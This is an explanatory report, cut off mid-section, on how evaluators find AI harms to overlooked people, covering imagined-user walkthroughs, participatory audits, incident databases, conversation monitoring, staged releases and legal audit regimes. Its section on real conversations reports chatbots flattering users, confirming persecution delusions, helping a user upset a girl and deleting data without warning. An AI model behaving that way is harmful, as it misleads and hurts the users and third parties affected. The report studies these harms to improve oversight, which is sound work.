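*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports on three teams that used the method on their own AI products. One product explained the moves of a game-playing program, another predicted frost damage to wine grapes, and the third was a prototype for scheduling irrigation. In eight sessions, the teams recorded 83 bugs of six types in the information the AI gave users. They fixed 47 of them.

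| Problem for the user | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The output is hard to interpret | 27 | 14 |
| There is no obvious reason to look at it | 19 | 10 |
| It isn't clear what to do next | 12 | 8 |
| The link between input and output is unclear | 9 | 7 |
| There is too little information | 9 | 4 |
| It isn't clear what has changed | 7 | 4 |

For example, the irrigation prototype described the soil in one plot as "OK". The team decided that Abi would want more detail and start checking the sensor graphs, so she might never reach the next plot, which was dry. The team did not fix this problem, which an accuracy test would have missed because the prototype was right about both plots.

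During the first five sessions, none of the teams considered that Abi might not believe the AI. One team suggested changing the method, and the researchers added a step in which teams consider what she would do if she believed the output and if she doubted it. The frost team then realised that its product gave a farmer who doubted it nothing to do. "The assumption is that you believe me," one member said. Two teams tried the new version for one session each and found 17 bugs. Two sessions are too few to show that the new version finds more bugs, but it did lead the teams to consider a situation they had repeatedly overlooked.

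The walkthroughs needed no users, only a few hours from a small team and one or two researchers. The teams still felt short of time, and all three used only Abi, so they may have missed problems that would affect people like Tim. The 83 bugs are also the teams' predictions about an imaginary person. For one product, 69 people tested either the original game or a fixed version. Those who used the fixed version understood the program's reasoning better, and the gap in understanding between men and women was smaller, but they were not significantly better at predicting the program's next move.

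A more basic weakness of imagined users is that they depend on what the team can imagine. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, an interviewee whose team had used personas for a recommendation system said the personas were "still basically what we imagined". The interviewee said it was unrealistic for a group of white people to understand Black artists' perspectives through fictional cards. GenderMag bases Abi's fixed traits on research, which protects against some wishful thinking. But those traits don't include poverty, disability or an unusual job, and a team that has never met a seasonal worker is unlikely to give Abi that background.

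### Letting affected people test the system

In a participatory audit, affected people choose what to test or judge the results. Their control varies widely. At one extreme, a company chooses the system, recruits the testers and writes the questions. At the other, affected people set the agenda and the company only receives their findings. Eleven of the 12 industry practitioners in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities* discussed designs at both extremes.

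What an audit can find depends partly on who sets the questions. A company that asks whether an answer is biased against women will mostly hear about bias against women. Six of the practitioners worried that too much guidance would make testers repeat the team's own blind spots. But with too little guidance, some testers had misunderstood the task or left out details that engineers needed. One practitioner pointed out that developers who lead an audit look for mistakes in a product, while affected people may think that the product shouldn't exist.

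*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes workshops with educators in Hawai'i, where local context shaped which outputs people found concerning and what tools they needed to investigate them. This supports letting a community help write the test questions, because a scoring rule from elsewhere might have marked those outputs as acceptable.

#### When the errors were useful

Users sometimes want something that a system's developers count as a failure. Pregnancy Justice, a US legal advocacy organisation, tracks cases in which prosecutors charge people with crimes related to pregnancy, pregnancy loss or birth. Researchers built the organisation a classifier that searches news articles for such cases, and staff began using it in November 2024. They labelled each article it sent them as relevant or irrelevant, and about two in five were irrelevant.

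Data Culture Group's *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes how the researchers tried to fix this. They retrained the simple model on the staff's labels, which cut its false positive rate from 55% to 10%. The best of the more complicated models they tried reached 7% but took at least 31 times as long to run. They also tried accepting only articles with a higher score, which removed more irrelevant articles but missed some that mattered.

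When the researchers explained this last trade-off, the staff said they wanted the false positives, because articles about related policies and criminal cases helped them understand the wider situation. The engineers had been measuring the tool as a filter, but the staff were also using it to discover related material. Searching the tool's errors would not have revealed this, because the engineers had wrongly counted these useful articles as errors.

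The conversation took place after the tool was in use, but the researchers could have had it before building anything. They spoke with users, but the people facing charges are affected too and might have had other concerns, such as how the organisation stores articles that name them. The staff's answer suits a tool that helps a few people read the news, but a false positive in the city's benefit system stops someone's rent money.

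#### How much do affected people find that specialists miss?

Several studies describe problems that ordinary users noticed and experts had overlooked, but a count of such problems is much harder to find. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports a workshop in which 16 people at a conference looked for harms to queer people in four AI scenarios. There was no comparison with specialists working on the same systems, so the paper acknowledges that it can't show the participants found anything a technical audit would miss. The participants also had technical backgrounds, so they were partly specialists.

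*WeAudit* (2025) tested a website where users report problems with AI-generated images and discuss each other's reports. Over three weeks, 17 users posted 62 comments on 43 reports. Some comments added evidence, and others suggested fixes. All the AI practitioners who took part found that the discussions gave them insights they could act on, beyond those in the reports. This is good evidence that discussion improves reports, but it doesn't show how many of the problems were new to specialists.

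Settling this, like settling whether diverse teams find more failures, would take a direct comparison of the two groups on the same system. Until someone makes one, we have good reasons to include affected people and many examples that support doing so, but no estimate of how much they add.

User audits will miss some harms too. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) notes that they mostly reveal harms that people notice and dislike. A chatbot that flatters someone into a bad decision may get a good review from that person. Patients whom the cost model ranked too low would have noticed nothing to report.

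#### From a report to a repair

Engineers often combine ratings by majority vote, which works well for labelling pictures of cats but badly for finding rare harms. If only one of 40 raters recognizes a phrase in a sentence as an insult, a majority vote will record the sentence as harmless. One practitioner said that a team may most need to hear from the rater who contradicts everyone else, whose answers it would normally discard.

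Acting on every complaint would overwhelm a team with thousands of reports. A practical alternative is to have someone read the reasons behind minority answers and test the serious concerns further. This takes time, and one practitioner complained of having no efficient way to combine numbers with written explanations.

Managers also tend to ask for percentages. When developers asked one practitioner what share of users disliked a recommendation, the practitioner could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called "distracting and counterproductive". In other companies, users' own words were more persuasive than statistics. One practitioner found that business owners took users' complaints more seriously than a data scientist's graphs.

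### Criticisms of participatory audits

One criticism is that companies get valuable work for little or nothing. All 12 practitioners said they paid their testers, but some hoped people would eventually volunteer, as they do on Wikipedia. One company rewarded good testers with stars and a leaderboard. Another had discussed paying for good feedback but dropped the idea because it couldn't define "good". Paying by the hour would avoid this problem, although the company would also pay for some hours that produce nothing.

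Paying testers doesn't remove every burden of the work. The people best able to recognise an insult are often those it has hurt before, and they may have to read hundreds during an audit. Content moderators can suffer lasting psychological harm from similar work. It would help to let testers stop at any time and to use software to find more examples once a person has identified the pattern.

Critics also object that a few people speak for many. The 16 conference participants can't represent all queer people, and six of the 12 practitioners relied heavily on personal contacts to recruit testers. One US company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to check its labels for the sea between them, whose name the two countries dispute. Another team began considering combinations of identities but got lost when the categories "blew up into a billion".

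A team doesn't need a representative sample to find a problem. One person can show that a form rejects her name, and the team can then measure how many others have the same trouble. Representation matters much more when a company uses an audit to decide which problems to address first, or to claim that a community approves of its product, since sixteen people can't give approval on a community's behalf.

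The most serious criticism is that companies can ignore what they learn. Practitioners said that a complaint from a prestigious research institute would take priority over one from a community college student, and that business teams sometimes dismissed reports from people outside the target market. Another practitioner said that data scientists wanted large amounts of evidence before they would approve a study with a marginalised group, but that this evidence did not exist because nobody had studied the group. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that research on user audits has mostly consisted of small case studies, in which turning feedback into action was also difficult.

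*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities* suggests borrowing a rule from computer security. Researchers who find a security flaw often give the company a fixed period to repair it, and publish the flaw if the company does nothing. The same rule would give testers some power and protect companies from surprise headlines, which six of the practitioners feared. The rule works best when testers can prove the problem and outsiders care about it. A benefit claimant may be able to prove a problem but have no audience, so she would probably need support from a charity or journalist.

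### The claimant with an irregular income

In the invented city, 2% of honest claimants have irregular incomes. The tool wrongly flags 40% of them and 3% of other honest claimants. Some methods are more likely than others to reveal this gap before the city starts holding anyone's rent money.

| Method | What the city needs first | Would it find her? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated subgroup search | Past claims with correct outcomes, and several months of income data | Possibly, if caseworkers decided her past claims correctly |
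| Outlier search | The same | Possibly, as one of many unusual claimants |
| Simulated conversations | A chatbot that claimants talk to, and a scenario about seasonal work | No, because the tool never talks to her |
| GenderMag walkthrough | A prototype and a few hours of staff time | Probably not, but it could show whether a caseworker can correct the error |
| Participatory audit | Money, trusted contacts and claimants who do seasonal work | Probably, if the city recruits someone like her |

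A test on 1,000 honest claims would produce about 37 wrong flags, 8 of them for people with irregular incomes. A search program could group those 8 together if the data showed income over several months. If the data showed only last month's income, the program might group them with other people who had recently started a job. If one in five people with new jobs has an irregular income, a fresh sample of 40 people with new jobs would produce about 4 wrong flags, compared with about 16 in a sample of 40 people with irregular incomes. The city would know there was a problem but could easily fix the wrong thing.

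An outlier search would have a similar difficulty. If it marked the 50 most unusual claims, and these included claims from 15 of the 20 people with irregular incomes, the tool's error rate would be about 14% for the outliers and 3% for the rest, but someone would still have to notice what those 15 people had in common.

Both searches depend on the city's records being right. If caseworkers used to refuse seasonal workers by mistake, the flags on those claims would look correct, and neither search would find the errors. A claimant could tell the city that the refusals were wrong.

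Recruiting claimants at random would rarely help. Ten randomly chosen claimants would include nobody with an irregular income about 82% of the time, and the city would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of including one. The city would do better to ask farm workers' unions, or welfare advisers who have seen hundreds of claims go wrong. An adviser could describe the problem in an afternoon, even without having done seasonal work.

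The city should therefore start with claimants and advisers, even though they can't tell it how common the problem is. Once it knows to look for irregular incomes, it can collect several months of pay records and test the tool on a few hundred of the roughly 2,000 people concerned. It should also run a walkthrough in which Abi is a caseworker who doubts a score. If the screen doesn't show her the reason for the flag or give her a quick way to release the money, a claimant could wait weeks for help with rent even after someone notices the mistake.

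## How can missed cases be found after release?

Even if the city consults welfare advisers and corrects its tool for irregular incomes, the tool will still fail some people whose circumstances nobody mentioned. Once the tool is in use, the city can learn about these people from complaints, published accounts of similar failures and records of what the tool did, though each source leaves out different people.

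### Complaints and appeals

People can appeal a decision only if they know about it. The city's claimant knows her rent money is late, but she may blame a slow office. Her complaint would then go to the payments team, and nobody would check the tool.

People who know about a decision may still not appeal. Before any correction, the city's tool wrongly flags 800 people with irregular incomes and 2,940 others. Suppose 20% of the others appeal, but only 5% of the people with irregular incomes do, because they work long hours in season and often change address. The city would receive 628 appeals. Only 40 would come from people with irregular incomes, who make up 21% of the people wrongly flagged but would file 6% of the appeals.

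The city could partly correct for this by having a second caseworker recheck a random sample of flagged claims, whether or not anyone appealed. It could also accept reports from landlords and welfare advisers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has procedures for safety concerns that users or third parties report. Austin's school district was able to document Waymo's violations because its buses carried cameras, but few affected people have a recording of what happened to them.

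### How an incident database works

Complaints usually stay inside the organisation that receives them. The AI Incident Database collects cases that have become public, so that other developers can avoid repeating them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains what the database's editors do with a submission.

A news article, court filing or other document enters the database as a report. An editor checks whether it describes a specific event that harmed someone or nearly did, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If the event is already in the database, the editor adds the report to its record. Otherwise, the editor creates a new incident record with a neutral description of about 500 characters and tags for who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed.

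A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

Researchers then sort the incidents by type of harm. Two people independently classified each incident under an older scheme, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. An MIT tracker now uses a language model to classify the incidents and rate their severity. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a separate collection, in which one model discards irrelevant news events and a larger one classifies the rest. Automated methods can process far more articles than human editors can, but they can't find a case that nobody wrote about.

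The main weakness of incident databases is that they miss cases nobody reports. US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents, but AI had no such requirement when the AI Incident Database began, and the database relied on cases that had appeared in the popular or research press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the database, says this reliance on the media limits what developers can learn from the database about technical failures.

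Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and anything reported in English. They expect it to under-represent harms to marginalised groups and harms that happen inside private organisations or as "ordinary administration". *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, acknowledges that it has a similar gap because companies and governments disclose few of the cases that only they know about.

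A wrongly held housing payment is ordinary administration, so it would enter the database only if a journalist, lawyer or researcher took an interest. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of how dangerous a system is, since a company may have many because it has many users or attracts many reporters. The database is more useful as a source of ideas for tests, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen.

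### Searching real conversations

Chatbot companies can search users' conversations for failures, including ones that nobody reported. This matters most for rare situations that tests barely cover. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found only 73 queries about suicidal thoughts in the health benchmarks it examined, only nine of them in conversational benchmarks. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a chatbot that handled all nine well could still fail in up to 28% of similar conversations.

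In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often such situations arise in ChatGPT. The company wrote detailed descriptions of warning signs, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to measure how often the signs appeared in real conversations (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

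| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many of these people would have been unwell without it. OpenAI said the estimates were provisional and might change materially as its methods improved.

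OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes new safeguards but does not update the rates. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, gives figures for usage time instead. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. Even with an average that low, a small number of teenagers could easily be in serious trouble.

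#### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a less obvious harm, disempowerment, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if an AI system leads them to believe something false, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped similar cases and summarised them, so the researchers did not have to read private conversations.

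| What the model detected | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | 5,000 |

In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that spies or relatives were persecuting them. In others, people sent romantic messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. The share was less than 1% for conversations about software, which made up around 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who ask for personal advice.

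Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would fail this standard only on the severe cases. The study also examined each conversation alone. Someone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again would not appear among the 270.

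Complaints would reveal little of this harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower when users had acted on the AI's advice, often because they already regretted doing so.

#### Looking for users who become upset

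Both of these analyses began with a list of harms. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that needs no such list. Language models search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to include behaviour that broke OpenAI's rules for the model. In one, a user asked for code to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and the code deleted entire rows without a warning or a backup.

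This method would probably miss many of the people in Anthropic's study, because they were pleased to be told that their suspicions were correct. It also covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People outside the conversation are even harder to find. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The search found the case because the user became anxious, not because of anything that happened to the girl.

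### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that 0.15% of a chatbot's users are in crisis. A detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people in crisis, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of everyone else alone. Among a million users, 1,500 are in crisis and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. The share of flagged people who are in crisis is

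$$\frac{1{,}350}{1{,}350 + 9{,}985} \approx 12\%.$$

The detector is wrong about most of the people it flags because there are so many more people who are not in crisis. Counting flags would put the share of users in crisis at 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct the count:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} - (1 - \text{specificity})}.$$

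With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.15%, as it should. But a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the company thought the specificity was 99.1%, it would get 0.26%, and if it thought it was 98.9%, it would get 0.04%.

Clinicians could check a random sample of the flagged users, but they would also need to look for missed cases among the unflagged users. Only about one in 6,600 of those would be in crisis, so finding even a few would take a lot of reading. The share flagged also depends on the detector. *aipsy-judge* (2026) used three language models to look for crises in the same 3,000 test items. They flagged 16.2%, 12.0% and 10.7% of the items, although they largely agreed about which ones were crises.

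OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. Its October 2025 post does not give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell how far the true number might be from 1.2 million. Anthropic's rates are open to the same doubt. If its model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the 1,140 cases of severe reality distortion would be mistakes.

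### What to do about a flag

For a product with 800 million weekly users, the imagined detector would flag about 9 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

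A company can still act on a flag that is probably wrong if the action does little harm. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a banner that directs people to helplines when a detector flags a possible crisis. The detector also flags fiction about suicide, but someone writing a novel can ignore the banner. Sending the police to someone's home, or telling a teenager's parents about a private conversation, needs much stronger evidence. If only 12% of flags were correct, the company would do this to about seven people who were not in crisis for every one who was.

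Waiting for a second flag would reduce false alarms. If the detector's errors were independent from one conversation to the next, about 92% of the people it flagged twice would be in crisis. But the errors would not be independent, because the novelist's next chapter might trigger the detector again. Waiting also delays help for someone in a first crisis.

A dispute over ChatGPT's alerts for parents shows how hard this balance is to judge from outside. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Overall, the testing triggered only two parent alerts across 450 prompts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours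 to activate after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. According to 凤凰网, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

One alert can cover many prompts from the same account, so dividing two alerts by 450 prompts does not give a detection rate. But parents who expect to be alerted to a crisis may watch less closely, so an alert that arrives weeks late could be worse than none.

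Detection also achieves nothing without an adequate response. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that the company's monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. They say in their complaint that his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". If the allegation is true, the base rate would not excuse an inadequate response, because 200 flags for one person are far stronger evidence than a single flag.

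### Releasing a system in stages

An organisation can limit the damage from failures it hasn't found yet by releasing a system to a few people first and expanding only if they fare well. Suppose the city's tool wrongly flags 40% of people with irregular incomes, and wrongly stops the benefit of 1 claimant in 20,000, who then loses her home.

| Claimants in the stage | Wrong flags for irregular incomes | Chance that at least one person loses a home | Expected number who do |
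|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 800 | 99% | 5 |

The first stage would probably reveal the common fault before it harmed many people, if someone looked at the results by type of income, but it would probably miss the rare one. The city could pass two stages without an eviction and still have five when it released the tool to everyone, so it would have to keep watching after the last stage.

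A stopping rule states in advance which result will halt the release and who has the power to halt it. The city might pause the tool if a wrongly held payment leads to even one eviction notice, or if the error rate for any group the city tracks exceeds 10%. Setting the limits beforehand makes it harder for managers who have already paid for the tool to explain away a bad result. Each stage also has to last long enough for the harm to appear, because an eviction may come months after a missed payment.

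Frequent checks cause false alarms. If the city tested for an increase in missed rent ten times as the data accumulated, using the usual 5% threshold each time, a harmless tool would fail at least one test in about a fifth of releases. Statisticians can prevent this by setting stricter thresholds. For severe harms, the city might prefer to accept the false alarms, because a needless pause is much less serious than an eviction.

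A staged release protects people only if the organisation measures the right outcome. OpenAI first tested its sycophantic update on a small group of users, but mainly learned that they liked it.

### Following patients over time

Some organisations that run AI health services track what happens to their patients. Fuletra and You interviewed several of them for *How AI evaluation works in practice* (2026). Pinky Promise, a women's reproductive health service, records whether patients take their medication and whether their symptoms go away. Intelehealth, a non-profit that provides remote medical care, is developing a tool that suggests diagnoses and treatments to doctors. Intelehealth tracks how often doctors edit or reject the suggestions and how long consultations take. Teams use such results to decide whether to continue, change or pause a system.

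These measures reflect patients' lives much more directly than an exam score does, and they are available sooner than the results of a long trial. But without a comparison group they can't show what the system caused, since many symptoms go away without treatment. They can also be ambiguous, since doctors may make fewer edits either because the suggestions have improved or because the doctors have stopped reading them carefully.

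Missed cases are harder to find when patients stop replying. Suppose a service follows up 1,000 patients, 700 reply, and 90% of those have recovered. The true recovery rate could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how many of the other 300 recovered. Some of them may have stopped replying because the advice failed them, so the service should try hardest to reach a random sample of the 300.

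### Does this make the public the test subjects?

Learning from deployment means some people get hurt before a company discovers what is wrong. A medical researcher must normally ask each patient before trying an unproven drug, but a company that releases an unproven chatbot exposes far more people, most of whom do not think they are taking part in a test.

Sheahan replies that "unknown unknowns" arise only under the full range of real use. The arithmetic supports this for very rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million conversations, testers would need about three million realistic conversations.

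The reply does not excuse a company for missing failures it could have looked for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators used to search conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for psychological distress. Executives were receiving emails from users about strange conversations in March 2025, according to MIT Media Lab's copy of the same article. Safety researchers had also suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but the company took months to adopt the idea. OpenAI was slow to collect the evidence that was supposed to justify the risk the public was already bearing.

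Consent would make the practice easier to defend, but a user who lets OpenAI analyse her conversations has agreed only to share data, not to take a risk. Chatbot companies could ask for volunteers to try new versions early and tell them what hasn't been tested. The city can't rely on consent in the same way, because a claimant who needs rent money can't realistically refuse. It could at least tell her that a tool scored her claim and let her choose to have a person check it without a longer wait.

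Where people can't freely consent, the organisation should have to meet a higher standard of reversibility. OpenAI could restore an earlier model within days, but that does not undo what someone did on the advice of the model it replaced. The city can't reverse an eviction, so it should first have the tool score claims without holding payments, and compare the scores with caseworkers' decisions. Once the tool starts holding payments, the city could keep an emergency fund for anyone whose rent falls due during a check.

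Redress means putting things right for the people a failure has harmed. Atherton and McGregor list refunds, compensation, medical support, reinstatement and apologies as examples. If claimants have to apply for redress, it will miss the same people as complaints do. When the city discovers a fault, it should search its old records for everyone the fault could have affected, recheck their claims and pay them without waiting to be asked. To do this, the city would have to keep each score and the reasons for it, and set aside money for redress before releasing the tool.

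## Do required audits and impact assessments find them?

Developers often have little commercial reason to look for harm to particular groups, so some governments require organisations to look. Some of their rules require an impact assessment, a forecast of what a system might do to people, usually written before anyone uses the system. An impact evaluation, by contrast, measures what happened. An assessment of the invented city's tool might include a warning that it could wrongly flag people with irregular incomes, but could not show how many of them missed their rent as a result.

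A forecast can prevent harm, but like a walkthrough with an imagined user, it covers only the people its writers think of.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The 2024 version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had 51 questions about risks and 34 about ways to reduce them. Each answer earns points. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the points add up to a raw impact score for the risks and a mitigation score for how the department manages them.

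If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off its raw score. The system's level, from one to four, depends on the resulting score as a percentage of the maximum, with cut-offs at 25%, 50% and 75%. For example, a system with a raw score of 52% would be at level 3, where a person must make the final decision. With enough mitigation points, its score would fall to about 44%, which is level 2, where software may decide alone.

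One completed form in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning tool for managing work on Employment Insurance claims. The tool had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which earned no deduction. This put it at level 1, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify claimants. According to the form, officers will go ahead with recalculating a claim if the client asks about it, but claimants who have never heard of the tool have less reason to ask.

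The score depends on what the officials answering the questionnaire know, so a department that had never considered seasonal workers could answer every question honestly and still get a low score. The officials in charge of the questionnaire call it a work in progress and have changed its questions and scoring, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

Publishing the forms has had some practical value. An account from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who uses them to understand how algorithms affect decisions about his clients. The forms give people outside government a place to start, but this account is not evidence that a department changed a system because of its score.

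### The European assessment that hasn't started

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many "high-risk" systems. The duty falls mainly on public bodies and on companies that provide public services, but it also covers businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use it;
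- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how staff will oversee it;
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

They must then notify a regulator, and update the assessment if the facts change. These questions are more specific than a score, and an official who answered them carefully might think of the claimant with an irregular income, but another could write only "benefit applicants". Article 27 does not require anyone to measure what happens to those applicants later.

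The duty was set to begin on 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These uses include employment, education and access to essential services.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them. However, organisations may refer to a data protection assessment they have already written, and EDRi worries that this could become a shortcut. The concern is reasonable, because a data protection assessment of the invented city's tool would cover whether the city may use people's income records and keeps them secure, but it might barely cover late rent.

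The duty hasn't taken effect, so nobody can measure compliance with it yet. Amsterdam's welfare department did a human rights assessment voluntarily, and its experience gives some idea of what such an assessment can find. New York has had several years to enforce a narrower rule.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

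The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and then its impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The ratio for women is $0.40/0.50 = 0.80$. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful disparity, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

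Despite its name, the impact ratio doesn't estimate the tool's impact, because it doesn't compare the tool's results with those of hiring without it. Human recruiters might have advanced even fewer women. The ratio also can't show whether the tool advanced the right people.

#### The groups that audits can leave out

Auditors must report results for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They don't have to check disability, age or pregnancy. A tool that rejected everyone who stammered in a recorded interview could still have an impact ratio of 1 for every group in the audit.

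An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for leaving out the ratio.

The city's own worked example covers 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. Because they make up just 17 of the applicants, or 0.7%, an auditor could omit the one ratio that might cause concern.

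The provision has a sound statistical basis. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But auditors could combine several years of data instead of leaving the ratio out.

Audits can also miss disparities affecting larger groups, because the rule lets auditors combine data from several employers and kinds of job. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants for office jobs. Combined, it advances 90 of 200 from each group, for a ratio of 1. For office jobs alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. A Stanford study described in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

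For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers may use the scores very differently. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of those shares is 1, even if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten.

#### What employers published

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a Cornell report that found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. The others may not have been breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets these criteria, so an outsider can't easily tell an employer that ignored the law from one it doesn't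 cover.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116, in reports posted by 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The rules allow test data when employers lack enough real data, and one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, so it could not have found a group that the tool treats badly.

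In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, $s$ of them selected, and $x$ applicants have no recorded group, the group's selection rate must lie between

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio for women would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.20. Under similarly extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%. The 28% figure is more realistic, but people who decline to give their race may differ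 from those who do.

#### Whether anything changed

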